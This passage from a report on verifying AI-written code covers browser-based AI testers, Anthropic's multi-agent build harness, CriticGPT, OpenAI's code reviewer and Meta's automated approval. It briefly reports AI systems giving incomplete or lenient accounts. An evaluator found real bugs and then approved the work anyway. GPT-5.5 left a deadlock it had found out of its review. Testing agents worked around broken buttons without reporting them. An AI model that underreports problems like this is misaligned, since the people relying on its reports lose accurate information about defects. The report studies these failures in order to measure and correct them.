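Faults of omission are harder to imitate, because a tool can't alter a line that the programmer never wrote. Suppose the specification added a service charge for groups of eight or more, and the author model forgot it. Every mutant of `split_bill` would also lack the charge, so tests could kill them all and still miss the fault.

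AdverTest's success in catching a real bug in the Python project Haystack illustrates the problem. The bug was a missing error-handling clause. The mutant agent changed that clause in the fixed program, which prompted the tester to write a test that also caught the original bug. In the faulty program, the agent would have had no clause to change, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. This could be a serious gap for AI-written code, since many of the bugs in Caridad's study were missing behaviour.

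Tests can miss a wrong specification in a similar way. If nobody had written down that whoever booked the table pays all the leftover cents, the repaired `split_bill` would pass its tests even though both were wrong. Even someone who knew the rule wouldn't find the mistake by testing (100, 3), because only one cent is left over and the shares are 34, 33, 33 either way.

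## Testing the running application as a user would

A test suite can kill every mutant of `split_bill` while the web page that should call it still fails. The page might send the wrong total, show the shares from the previous bill, or never call the function. To find such faults, a tester has to open the application and use it.

### Faults that appear only in use

Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) read a tenth of the 2,043 bug reports from four open-source web applications so that the bugs they planted in their *WebTestPilot* experiment would be realistic. They excluded crashes and purely cosmetic faults and settled on four kinds of bug: missing controls, controls that did nothing, links that led to the wrong page, and wrong data. One control that did nothing was a filter button in the invoicing program InvoiceNinja, which always left the full list on screen. An example of wrong data was a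 statement for one client with another client's name and address.

Other faults appear only after several actions in a certain order. If a shopper applies a 10% discount and then removes an item, the shop has to recalculate the discount, and testing each step separately may not reveal a failure to do so. On the restaurant page, a user might split a bill among three people and then change the number to four. If the page adds a fourth name but keeps the three stored shares, every test of `split_bill` will still pass, because the fault is in the page, which didn't call the function again.

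Such failures are easy to find in AI-written applications. *FlowCheck* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable (a service that builds web applications from descriptions) each build four small applications and then change them in three more stages. The researchers checked every stage by hand against expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system.

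### The tester's cycle

A model that tests the restaurant page repeats five steps:

1. It reads the state of the page from a screenshot or from the list of elements that the browser holds.
2. It chooses an action that might break something, such as changing the number of people after splitting the bill.
3. It carries out the action with a browser tool such as Playwright, which lets a program click, type and take screenshots.
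4. It compares the new state with the agreed behaviour. There should now be four shares, and they should add up to the bill.
5. If they don't, it starts again from a clean page, repeats the actions, and reports the fault if it recurs.

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) presents a baseline agent for testing games that works in much this way. When something looks wrong, the agent notes the action, what happened, what should have happened and which rule this might violate. It then tries to reproduce the problem and reports it only if its confidence is high enough.

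The comparison in step 4 is less reliable than it looks. Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same screenshot ten times each, asked whether the shopping cart contained only one item, and got seven different answers. Errors like this add up over a long test. If a model judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all the steps in a 20-step test correctly only about 36% of the time.

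The WebTestPilot system uses a model to copy the page's contents into structured data, which ordinary code then checks. For example, after a shopper adds a camera, the code checks that the cart contains the earlier items plus the camera and that the subtotal has risen by the camera's price. The model can still misread the page or write the wrong check, but the code always gives the same result for the same data.

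### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that builds whole applications from a short request. It has three agents, all running Claude. A planner expands the request into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator uses the application through Playwright and reports what is wrong.

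The planner describes features but leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on the plan. In the first version of the system, the generator then built one feature per sprint. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator could object that this was the wrong thing to build. They exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

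After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the application and checked the server and the database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received the list of problems.

Agreeing on the tests in advance stops the generator from redefining success to fit what it has built, but the agreed definition may still be wrong. A model wrote the specification from a sentence or two, and two agents running the same model negotiated the tests, so all three could misunderstand what the user wanted in the same way.

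Rajasekaran gives three examples of bugs that the evaluator found in the game maker:

- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user began and ended the drag.
- The delete key didn't remove a selected object, because the code checked two variables and clicking on the object set only one of them.
- A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server read the word "reorder" in the address as a frame number.

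In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, say the unit tests missed the last bug. That is plausible, since a test that calls the reordering function directly bypasses the server code that reads addresses. The evaluator must have read the code as well as used the program, because its report on the delete key identified the faulty line.

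### Tuning a lenient evaluator

The evaluator was much less useful at first. Anthropic wrote in its post that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent." The evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. It worked separately from the generator, so its leniency didn't come from sharing a conversation with it. In Caridad's study, GPT-5.5 similarly found a deadlock but left it out of its review.

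Rajasekaran corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs, finding where he disagreed with its judgment, and changing its instructions accordingly. He found the grades reasonable only after several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took many clicks to reach.

This procedure needs a person who can recognise a bad verdict, and it makes the evaluator's verdicts match that person's. Rajasekaran doesn't report how many false alarms the tuned evaluator raised. As with a hostile review prompt, a team that copies the method should also test the evaluator on features that work.

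### Twenty minutes against six hours

Using Claude Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full system the same request to build a game maker. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. In the full system's program, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character sank into a platform and later got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

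One run of each shows that the full system can produce a playable game and that a single agent can fail to, but not how often either happens. Even if both had a 50% chance of success, the full system would succeed and the single agent would fail one time in four.

The comparison also can't show what the evaluator contributed, because the full system had a planner, sprints and a much larger budget too. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times. If only one run in ten gave a playable game, 22 runs would produce at least one about 90% of the time, though someone would have to try the games to find it.

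A later run shows the evaluator's role more clearly. After Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints because the new model could build for over two hours without losing track. The evaluator now tested the application only after the generator had finished a complete build. Rajasekaran asked this version to build a program for composing and mixing music in the browser.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
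|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First test | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second test | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third test | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

Without the evaluator, the run would have ended after about 2 hours and 12 minutes, at a cost of $71.54, and the user would have received a program that looked finished but couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. The second test found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The three tests cost $10.39 in total, while the builds that acted on the results of the first two cost another $42.77.

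This comparison is fairer than the first because it uses the same program before and after criticism. But it is still one run, and a generator might have found some of the missing features by itself if told to look for them.

In the talk with Wilson, Prabaker said the music program cost roughly half as much as earlier runs. But a music program and a game maker are different tasks, so this doesn't show how much the simpler system saves. Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator was no longer necessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but still helped with harder parts. What a model can do alone presumably changes with every new model, so a team would have to check each time where the evaluator still helps.

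### How many defects the agents find

Four studies from 2026 measured agents on software with known defects. Jiang's used games and Teoh's used web applications. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 web applications that Lovable built, and *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Android apps with real faults from GitHub. The table gives one result from each study. The *WebTestBench* result is for the model with the highest combined score for recall and precision, and the others are for the best system or setting in a single run.

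| Study | Software | Defects | What the tester received | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 100 AI-built web applications | Unplanned faults that people found | The original request | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 Android apps | 26 real bugs | A task that leads past the bug | 28.1% | About 38% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 30 AI-built games | 124 confirmed bugs | Design documents and source code | 48.4% | Not reported |
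| Teoh and colleagues | 4 open-source web applications | 100 planted bugs | Each step and its expected result | 96% | 96% |

The 38% is an estimate from the F1 score that Gao and colleagues report. All four studies used models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

The results differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. Teoh and colleagues gave the tester a written procedure and planted one bug somewhere along it, so the tester knew where to go and what to expect. The task still isn't trivial, since PinATA, an earlier system given the same instructions, detected 69% of the bugs with a precision of only 26%. WebTestPilot also detected 22 of 23 real bugs reproduced from GitHub, compared with 15 for PinATA. But the 96% measures how well WebTestPilot checks known requirements and doesn't indicate how many unknown faults it would find.

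Kong's AI testers had to work out for themselves what to check. People had written a checklist for each application and recorded which items failed. The best-scoring model, GPT-5.1, found a third of those defects and made about three false reports for every correct one. Some false reports came from agents that judged a page before it had finished updating. Models also made the opposite error, often passing an item because they had seen no clear sign of failure.

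When Kong and colleagues gave the testers the human checklist, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33.3% to 63.4%, so choosing what to check was a large part of the difficulty. Even with the checklist, GPT-5.1 missed more than a third of the defects.

The Android study found two habits that make an ordinary agent a poor tester. Developers train these agents to complete tasks, so when a button doesn't work, the agent often looks for another way to reach its goal and never mentions the button. In other cases, it assumes it clicked in the wrong place. In one app, a button called "Clear Completed" left the completed tasks on the list, and the agents made both mistakes.

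Gao and colleagues' system, GUITester, divides the work among agents. One only watches for unexpected behavior and stops the current step when it sees any. Another looks at screenshots with the clicks marked on them and decides whether the app or the tester was at fault. With the same model doing the clicking, recall rose from 16.7% to 28.1%. Over three attempts, GUITester found the defect at least once in 47.9% of tasks. Every task led past a defect, so an agent that had to choose its own route would probably find fewer.

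Jiang and colleagues don't report precision for their main experiment, but their other figures give some idea of how often agents raise false alarms. During the games' development, agents produced 378 candidate bug reports, and three professional quality assurance engineers rejected 254 of them, or 67%. The remaining 124 became the answer key. As in Stone's study of reviewers, the answer key omits any bug that no agent noticed, so the true recall is probably lower than 48.4%. The agents also sent commands directly to the game's server, so they didn't have to click in the right place.

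### Taste, depth and timing

A program can check that the shares add up, but there is no exact oracle for whether the page is pleasant or a new user will understand it. Anthropic replaced "Is this design beautiful?" with criteria such as originality and craft, and showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores. This made its grades more consistent with one person's taste. The generator also saw the criteria, which changed what it made. The phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs toward a similar look. Rajasekaran often preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

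The evaluator could set the tempo and lay down a melody in the music program, but because Claude cannot hear, it could not judge how the music sounded. The people who listened thought the music was poor.

A tester can also stop too early. In Jiang's experiment, the best model found 25% of the bugs in 50 steps and 48.4% in 500. It found most of the easy bugs within 300 steps, but near the end it was still finding hard ones, which were contradictions between events far apart in the game. An agent without a memory of earlier steps kept returning to places it had already tested, so a tester needs a record of where it has been and what remains. It should include this record in its report even when it finds no faults, because that result means little if it opened only the first page.

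Taking more turns doesn't guarantee that a model will find more defects, though. In Kong's study, GPT-5.2 took more than twice as many turns as GPT-5.1 but found fewer defects (25.2% against 33.3%).

Faults that depend on timing can be hard to reproduce. If the restaurant page gets an exchange rate from an outside service, it may fail only when that service is slow, and work when a developer tries the same steps. If a fault appears in one run out of five, three repeat runs will all pass about 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. A few successful repeats therefore don't prove that the first observation was wrong.

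### Turning an observation into evidence

A useful report lets someone else repeat the test without asking the tester what it did. For the original `split_bill`, it might look like this:

```text
Start: new database, no saved bills
Steps: enter 1.00 under "Bill" and 3 under "People", press "Split"
Expected: three shares that add up to 1.00
Observed: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (screenshot attached)
Sent to server: total_cents = 100, n = 3
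Returned: 33, 33, 33
Repeated from the start: failed 3 times out of 3
```

The log helps to locate the cause of the symptom in the screenshot. The page sent the correct total to the server, so the fault must be in the backend. If the log had shown `total_cents = 1`, the developer would have looked at the form instead.

The starting state matters because an earlier test may have left data behind. Teoh and colleagues started a new copy of the application and restored its database before every test. If a fault depends on an outside service, a team can reduce variation by recording the service's response or the length of its delay and replaying it. The team can then see how the page handles that response or delay, but not how often either occurs with the real service.

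Once the steps are known, the tester can turn them into a script that runs without a model:

```python
page.get_by_label("Bill").fill("1.00")
page.get_by_label("People").fill("3")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Split").click()
shares = page.get_by_test_id("share")
expect(shares).to_have_count(3)
cents = [round(100 * float(s)) for s in shares.all_inner_texts()]
assert sum(cents) == 100
```

The line with `expect` waits for three shares to appear, so the test doesn't immediately fail on a slow page. The last line fails on the original function and passes on the repaired one, so the script can also check the repair. The script may stop working when somebody redesigns the page. In a small test by Teoh and colleagues, Playwright scripts still found the right element after an interface change in 29 of 40 cases, while WebTestPilot, which looks at the page again, found it in 39.

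Saved records can also help a team choose which verdicts to recheck. For *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, engineers checked 300 verdicts by a browser-controlling evaluator, using its screenshots and a list of its actions but without seeing the verdicts. In the 261 cases where the screenshots were enough to decide, they agreed with the evaluator 95% of the time. In the other 39, they had to inspect the live application, and they agreed only 38.5% of the time. Those cases may have been harder, but a team with little time for checking could start with the reports it can't judge from the saved evidence.

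## Missed bugs and false alarms

Every finding takes somebody time to check, whether or not it is real. How much of that time is wasted depends partly on the reviewer and partly on how many faults the code contains.

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, and each flag counts as one finding. The table shows the results for two sets of 100 changes.

| | 20 of 100 changes are faulty | 5 of 100 changes are faulty |
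|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 12 | 3 |
| Sound changes flagged | 16 | 19 |
| Precision | 12 in 28 (43%) | 3 in 22 (14%) |
| Faulty changes among those not flagged | 8 in 72 (11%) | 2 in 78 (3%) |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. Its precision is lower in the second because the base rate (the share of changes that are faulty) is lower, so there is more sound code for it to flag by mistake.

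On a benchmark of 100 changes, half of them faulty, the same reviewer would flag 30 faulty changes and 10 sound ones, for a precision of 75%. If a team adopted it because of that figure, but only 5% of the team's own changes were faulty, about six in seven findings would be false. To reach 50% precision at that base rate, the reviewer would have to cut its false alarms on sound code from 20% to about 3%. Better author models lower the base rate, which makes high precision harder to reach.

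A model told to find faults may report too many, because an empty list looks like a failure to do the task. Developers can state in the prompt that an empty list is acceptable, but the model's training may still favor reporting problems.

### CriticGPT and longer lists

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example of a model trained specifically to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

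1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had a critic model, and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors rated several critiques of the altered code. They judged whether each critique caught the bug, whether it invented bugs or raised trivial objections, and how helpful it was overall.
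3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and over 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved.

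CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Most of its training examples contained a planted bug, so it had less practice with code that deserved no criticism. McAleese and colleagues had tried training on unaltered code alone, but raters agreed less about critiques of that code, and the resulting models were worse critics.

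Both test sets also contained only code with known bugs, so the 63% doesn't measure how CriticGPT behaves on sound code. In an experiment that comes closer, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic claimed to see a problem, people reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic found problems that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections did not substantially lower the rating.

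Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this trade-off. It makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest predicted ratings, and continues from those. Four rounds produce 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

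predicted rating + w × number of quoted passages

The weight w sets how much each extra comment adds to a critique's score. If one critique of `split_bill` has one comment and a predicted rating of 2.0, and another has four comments and a predicted rating of 1.1, the short one scores higher when w is 0.2 (2.2 to 1.9), but the long one scores higher when w is 0.5 (3.1 to 2.5). Changing w can therefore make the same trained critic brief or thorough, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help people most.

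Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. However, the experiments used short pieces of code with no other files to consult, and the researchers considered the rate of invented bugs "still quite high."

### When a finding is worth showing

OpenAI's later reviewer, part of its Codex models, works on whole repositories. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that precision matters more than recall for such a tool, because developers will stop using one that raises too many false alarms. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return. Their rule is to choose findings that maximise

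P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

The saving from a real finding is the harm it prevents. A developer has to check every finding, whether real or false, and a false one also does some damage, such as distracting the developer or leading to a needless repair.

OpenAI doesn't publish values for these costs, but suppose that a real finding saves 60 minutes, checking takes 5 and a false alarm costs another 10. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, its value in minutes is

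60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. So a finding can be worth showing even if it is probably wrong.

With these times, the reviewer in the table saves an average of 15 minutes per finding when 20 changes in 100 are faulty, and wastes about five and a half minutes when only 5 are. It breaks even when one change in 12 is faulty.

The threshold for showing a finding depends on what is at stake. A report of a security hole that would take 600 minutes to deal with later is worth showing if it has at least about a 2.5% chance of being correct. A style remark that saves two minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five minutes.

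Checking can also take much longer than five minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. If every check took an hour, a finding that saves 60 minutes would be worth showing only if it was certain. A reviewer can shorten the check by supplying evidence. Given the input (100, 3) and the shares 33, 33, 33, a developer can confirm the bug in `split_bill` in a minute, which lowers the threshold to about 16%.

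The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor one. A team can check that confidence by collecting findings the model rated at, say, 80% and seeing whether about four in five are real.

### What repository access adds

A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess about everything else. If a change calls `split_bill`, the reviewer may warn that n could be zero, even though a form elsewhere in the repository already rejects zero. It can also miss that another page expects the shares in a different order. Access to the rest of the code could reduce both false alarms and missed bugs.

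Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. OpenAI had experienced software engineers rate review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and they judged comments from the trained version, GPT-5-Codex, less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's.

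Instructions still strongly affect the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. Asking a model to report every possible issue raises recall and lowers precision, while asking only for critical faults it is certain of does the reverse. OpenAI lets teams adjust this balance for each repository.

OpenAI also distinguishes this reviewer from the automatic checks it uses to train models to write code. During training, catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms, and the checks can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer the developer's intent from incomplete descriptions. A checker that works well in training may therefore annoy the people who read its comments.

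### OpenAI's reviewer in use

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

The gap may exist because the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, because people give Codex different kinds of work, or because they care less about improving code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests differ and conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

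In a more controlled test, they took problems that an earlier reviewing model had flagged and people had confirmed, and measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different reasoning budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. A larger budget mostly improved its confidence estimates and reduced false alarms.

The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code at every budget, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Cutting the review budget may therefore reduce recall most on the code that people are least likely to have read. The reviewer and the author were the same underlying model, so shared blind spots could explain the difference, but the faults in Codex's code may also have been harder to find.

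Like Stone's answer key, the list of known problems leaves out any fault the earlier reviewers missed, so recall on all problems is probably lower than measured. The new reviewer also gets no credit for finding a real bug that isn't on the list.

### Why an accepted comment is not a verified bug

Companies can easily count how often a review comment leads to a code change, but that rate can overstate precision because a developer may accept a harmless suggestion when changing one line is quicker than arguing about it. If a reviewer asks for the repaired `split_bill` to put the larger shares last and the developer agrees, the comment counts as accepted, although the code was already correct. At OpenAI, developers often had Codex make the change, which made accepting a doubtful comment even less work.

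Developers also leave real bugs unfixed, because the bugs are unimportant or because the developer wrongly rejects the comment. Trębacz could have dismissed the correct comments on her own code if she had spent less time on them. She said even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. The 46% could therefore be higher or lower than the true precision.

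Approval ratings have the same weakness. Over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, but people don't react to every comment, and they may like one that turns out to be wrong. None of these figures shows how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Better evidence is a test that fails on the old code, passes on the new code and checks something the specification requires. To measure its reviewer's precision, a company could require such a test for a random sample of comments, including rejected ones, and have people judge those that no test can settle.

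### A benchmark with 1,505 known issues

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides an answer key of 1,505 issues in 200 pull requests from 50 open-source repositories in ten programming languages. The original human reviews supplied 391 of these issues. The other 1,114 came from six models that reviewed the same code, and 80 experienced engineers helped decide which of the models' comments were valid.

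*OpenCodeReview* compares its system with Claude Code and Codex on the benchmark, which some of the system's developers also built. A comment counted as correct if a language model judged that it raised the same concern as an item in the answer key, at the same place in the code. The table shows the results for two of the six models tested.

| Reviewer | Comments | Matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
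| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 266 | 74 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview with GPT-5.5 | 728 | 234 | 32.1% | 15.5% |

OpenCodeReview with Opus 4.6 had the best combined score in the study, an F1 of 25.1%. It made about four comments per pull request, while Claude Code with the same model made about 30. Claude Code matched 134 more issues but made 5,091 more comments, or 38 for each additional match. If all the unmatched comments were false, only about 3% of the extra comments would be correct, far below the 21% threshold.

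Many of the comments counted as false alarms may be valid, because the answer key is incomplete. If Zhang and colleagues had used only the human reviews, the benchmark would also have counted the 1,114 valid comments they added as false alarms. If all 1,114 came from the 2,145 model comments that the engineers examined, the engineers accepted 52% of the comments they examined, which is much higher than any precision in the table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger key is still incomplete, so the true precision is probably higher than the benchmark suggests.

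The recall figures are also hard to compare with those from other studies. In Caridad's experiment, GPT-5.5 found 62% of the serious bugs in Claude's pull requests, while Codex with GPT-5.5 found 4.9% of the issues in AACR-Bench. Caridad counted only serious bugs, whereas AACR-Bench doesn't weight issues by severity. Caridad had also told the model to make more comments. On AACR-Bench, Codex averaged just over one comment per pull request, too few to match many of the seven or eight issues in an average pull request.

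OpenCodeReview's second pass deletes only the comments that the changed code contradicts, which probably improves its precision. But the study compares whole systems, which also differ in how they choose files and search the repository, so it doesn't show how much the second pass contributes.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment complicates the case for repository access, because models that could explore the repository had higher precision but much lower recall. Given only the change and its description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 42.9% and a precision of 8.7%. As an agent with access to the repository, it had a recall of 10.1% and a precision of 39.9%. GPT-5.2's recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%, while its precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. OpenAI had reported gains in both measures. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues ran every model, including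 GPT-5.2, inside Claude Code.

### From 8,827 detections to 434

Security scanners often produce more reports than people can read. The security company Theori ran its AI-based scanner, Xint, on 28 applications that models had written or rewritten. According to Theori's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, the scans produced 8,827 detections. Removing duplicates left 513 findings, and further checking left 434.

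The 4.9% obtained by dividing 434 by 8,827 is not the scanner's precision, because most of the discarded detections were repeats, and a repeat of a real vulnerability isn't a false alarm. There were 17 detections for each distinct finding on average. Removing the repeats was still worthwhile because, at five minutes each, reading all 8,827 detections would take about 735 hours, while reading the 513 distinct findings would take about 43.

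Of the distinct findings, 85% survived checking. This is closer to a precision figure, but it depends on how well Theori checked its own scanner's results. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* repeats the company's account that it confirmed the findings with proof-of-concept exploits, small demonstrations that an attacker could use the flaw. Theori's report, however, describes the 434 findings as "not exploit-proven" and states that nobody ran them as live exploits. The evidence therefore seems to be mostly a second reading of the code, which is weaker than a successful attack.

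The share of findings that Theori kept also varied with the software. It was 94% (238 of 253) in a large content management system that a model had rewritten, and 75% (196 of 260) in the 27 small applications that models had built from scratch. The study doesn't measure recall, the share of existing bugs that were found.

The largest group of findings, 93 of the 434, concerned ways to overload a server. Theori says these usually depend on conditions such as the volume of data, so the number rated highly severe is an upper limit on how many are that serious in practice. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, told Help Net Security that models struggle with such faults because finding them requires knowing the system's limits, such as how many requests it should handle. Without that information, a model can easily report a harmless case or overlook a dangerous one.

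Other teams have separate agents check the findings. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes a security audit in which one set of agents tries to break the code and another tries to disprove each finding. Only findings that the second set can't disprove go into the report.

Suppose a checker of this kind removes three quarters of the false findings and a tenth of the real ones. With the figures in the first table, it would raise precision from 43% to 73% when 20 changes in 100 are faulty, and from 14% to 36% when 5 are, while recall would fall from 60% to 54%. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the reviewer would remove fewer false findings, so having it run the code should help more than having it reread the argument.

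### Meta's low-risk changes

A low base rate makes findings less reliable but clean results more reliable. In the first table, 11% of unflagged changes are faulty when the base rate is 20%, compared with 3% when it is 5%. A model may therefore be more useful for approving changes that are already likely to be safe than for finding the few faulty ones among them.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system in which a machine-learning model ranks each code change by how likely it is to cause an incident in a running service. By default, a change written by a person qualifies for automatic review only if it is among the safest 5%. For changes from automated tools with a good record, the limit can be the safest 50%.

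A language model then reads the change. It can approve the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or a security risk sends the change to a person, so a false alarm leads only to an ordinary human review. Some purely mechanical edits skip the language model because people have already approved the program that makes them.

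RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, developers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often, and production incidents occurred one fiftieth as often.

These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. It selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so those changes should cause fewer incidents even if the language model contributes nothing. The rates also cover all the changes it reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge itself. Adams and colleagues say the comparison isn't causal. A fairer test would be to send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

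Meta also delays merging changes made by automated tools so that a person can still reject them, and it releases new code to users gradually. A team that copied the automatic approval without these protections would be taking a greater risk.

### Trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review with no findings as a guarantee. In her talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer this way, though the problem was not yet prominent. The company reports that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but gives no figures. Such a count also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

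A useful AI reviewer could make a careful team worse off if people check only the changes it flags. Suppose 20 changes in 100 are faulty and a person working alone catches 70% of them, so 6 get through. If a model independently catches 60% and the person keeps reading every change with the same care, only 2.4 get through on average. But if the person checks only flagged changes, at least the 8 that the model misses get through, which is more than without the model. If the person would catch only half the faults alone, 10 would get through without the model, so the team could gain from it even if the person relied on it completely.

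Most respondents in the survey Kerner reported said a person usually checks what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not missed bugs, because those are in the code the tool didn't flag.

People can't read everything with equal care, so they need to choose where to look. Wesie would leave line-by-line review to automated tools and have people focus on possible attacks, overall design and product decisions. Meta sends people the changes with the highest predicted risk. Both approaches depend on knowing what the model tends to miss. A team can learn this only if people also examine a random sample of the changes that received a clean review.

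## Whether repair after criticism makes code better

Many tools send a reviewer's findings straight back to the author model, which then changes the code. The change may fix a real fault, but if the finding is a false alarm, the model edits code that was already right and may break it. A round of review and repair can therefore leave fewer correct programs than before.

### The balance of one round

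Suppose a share a of the programs is correct at the start. The reviewer flags a share r of the faulty programs (its recall) and a share q of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). A repair fixes a flagged faulty program with probability f, and a needless repair breaks a sound program with probability b. One round changes the share of correct programs by

(1 − a)·r·f − a·q·b

The first term counts the programs that the round fixes, and the second counts those that it breaks.

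This example uses illustrative values. It assumes that the reviewer flags 60% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, as in the previous section's first table, and that repairs fix 70% of the flagged faulty programs and break 30% of the flagged sound ones. If 80% of programs are correct at the start, one round of review and repair fixes 8.4% of all programs and breaks 4.8%, so accuracy rises to 83.6%. If 95% are correct, it fixes 2.1% and breaks 5.7%, so accuracy falls to 91.4%. The break-even starting accuracy is r·f/(r·f + q·b), or 87.5%, where r·f is the share of faulty programs that are flagged and fixed and q·b is the share of sound programs that are flagged and broken. A review loop that used to raise accuracy can therefore lower it once a better model writes the code, even if the reviewer is as good as before.

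If each flag counts as one finding, the same condition means that automatic repair raises accuracy only when precision, the share of findings that are real, exceeds b/(f + b), which is 30% here. In the earlier table, precision was 43% when 20 changes in 100 were faulty and 14% when 5 were. A developer might want to see a finding with a 21% chance of being right, because a developer can dismiss it, but an author model that acts on every finding needs more precise findings.

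Repeating the round doesn't avoid this. If the rates stayed constant, each round would move accuracy about halfway toward 87.5%, from above or below, so code that started at 95% would fall to 91.4% and then to 89.5%. In practice, the easy faults tend to be fixed first, so later rounds have lower recall and fewer successful repairs, which lowers the break-even point further.

### How the early gains shrank

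*Self-Refine* (2023) describes the loop in its simplest form. One model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it, using three prompts and no extra training. The reported gains include a rise in score from 44 to 67 on a task where the model had to write text containing a given set of words.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the feedback prompt had explained this task more fully than the prompt for the first attempt. In the paper's own run with the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

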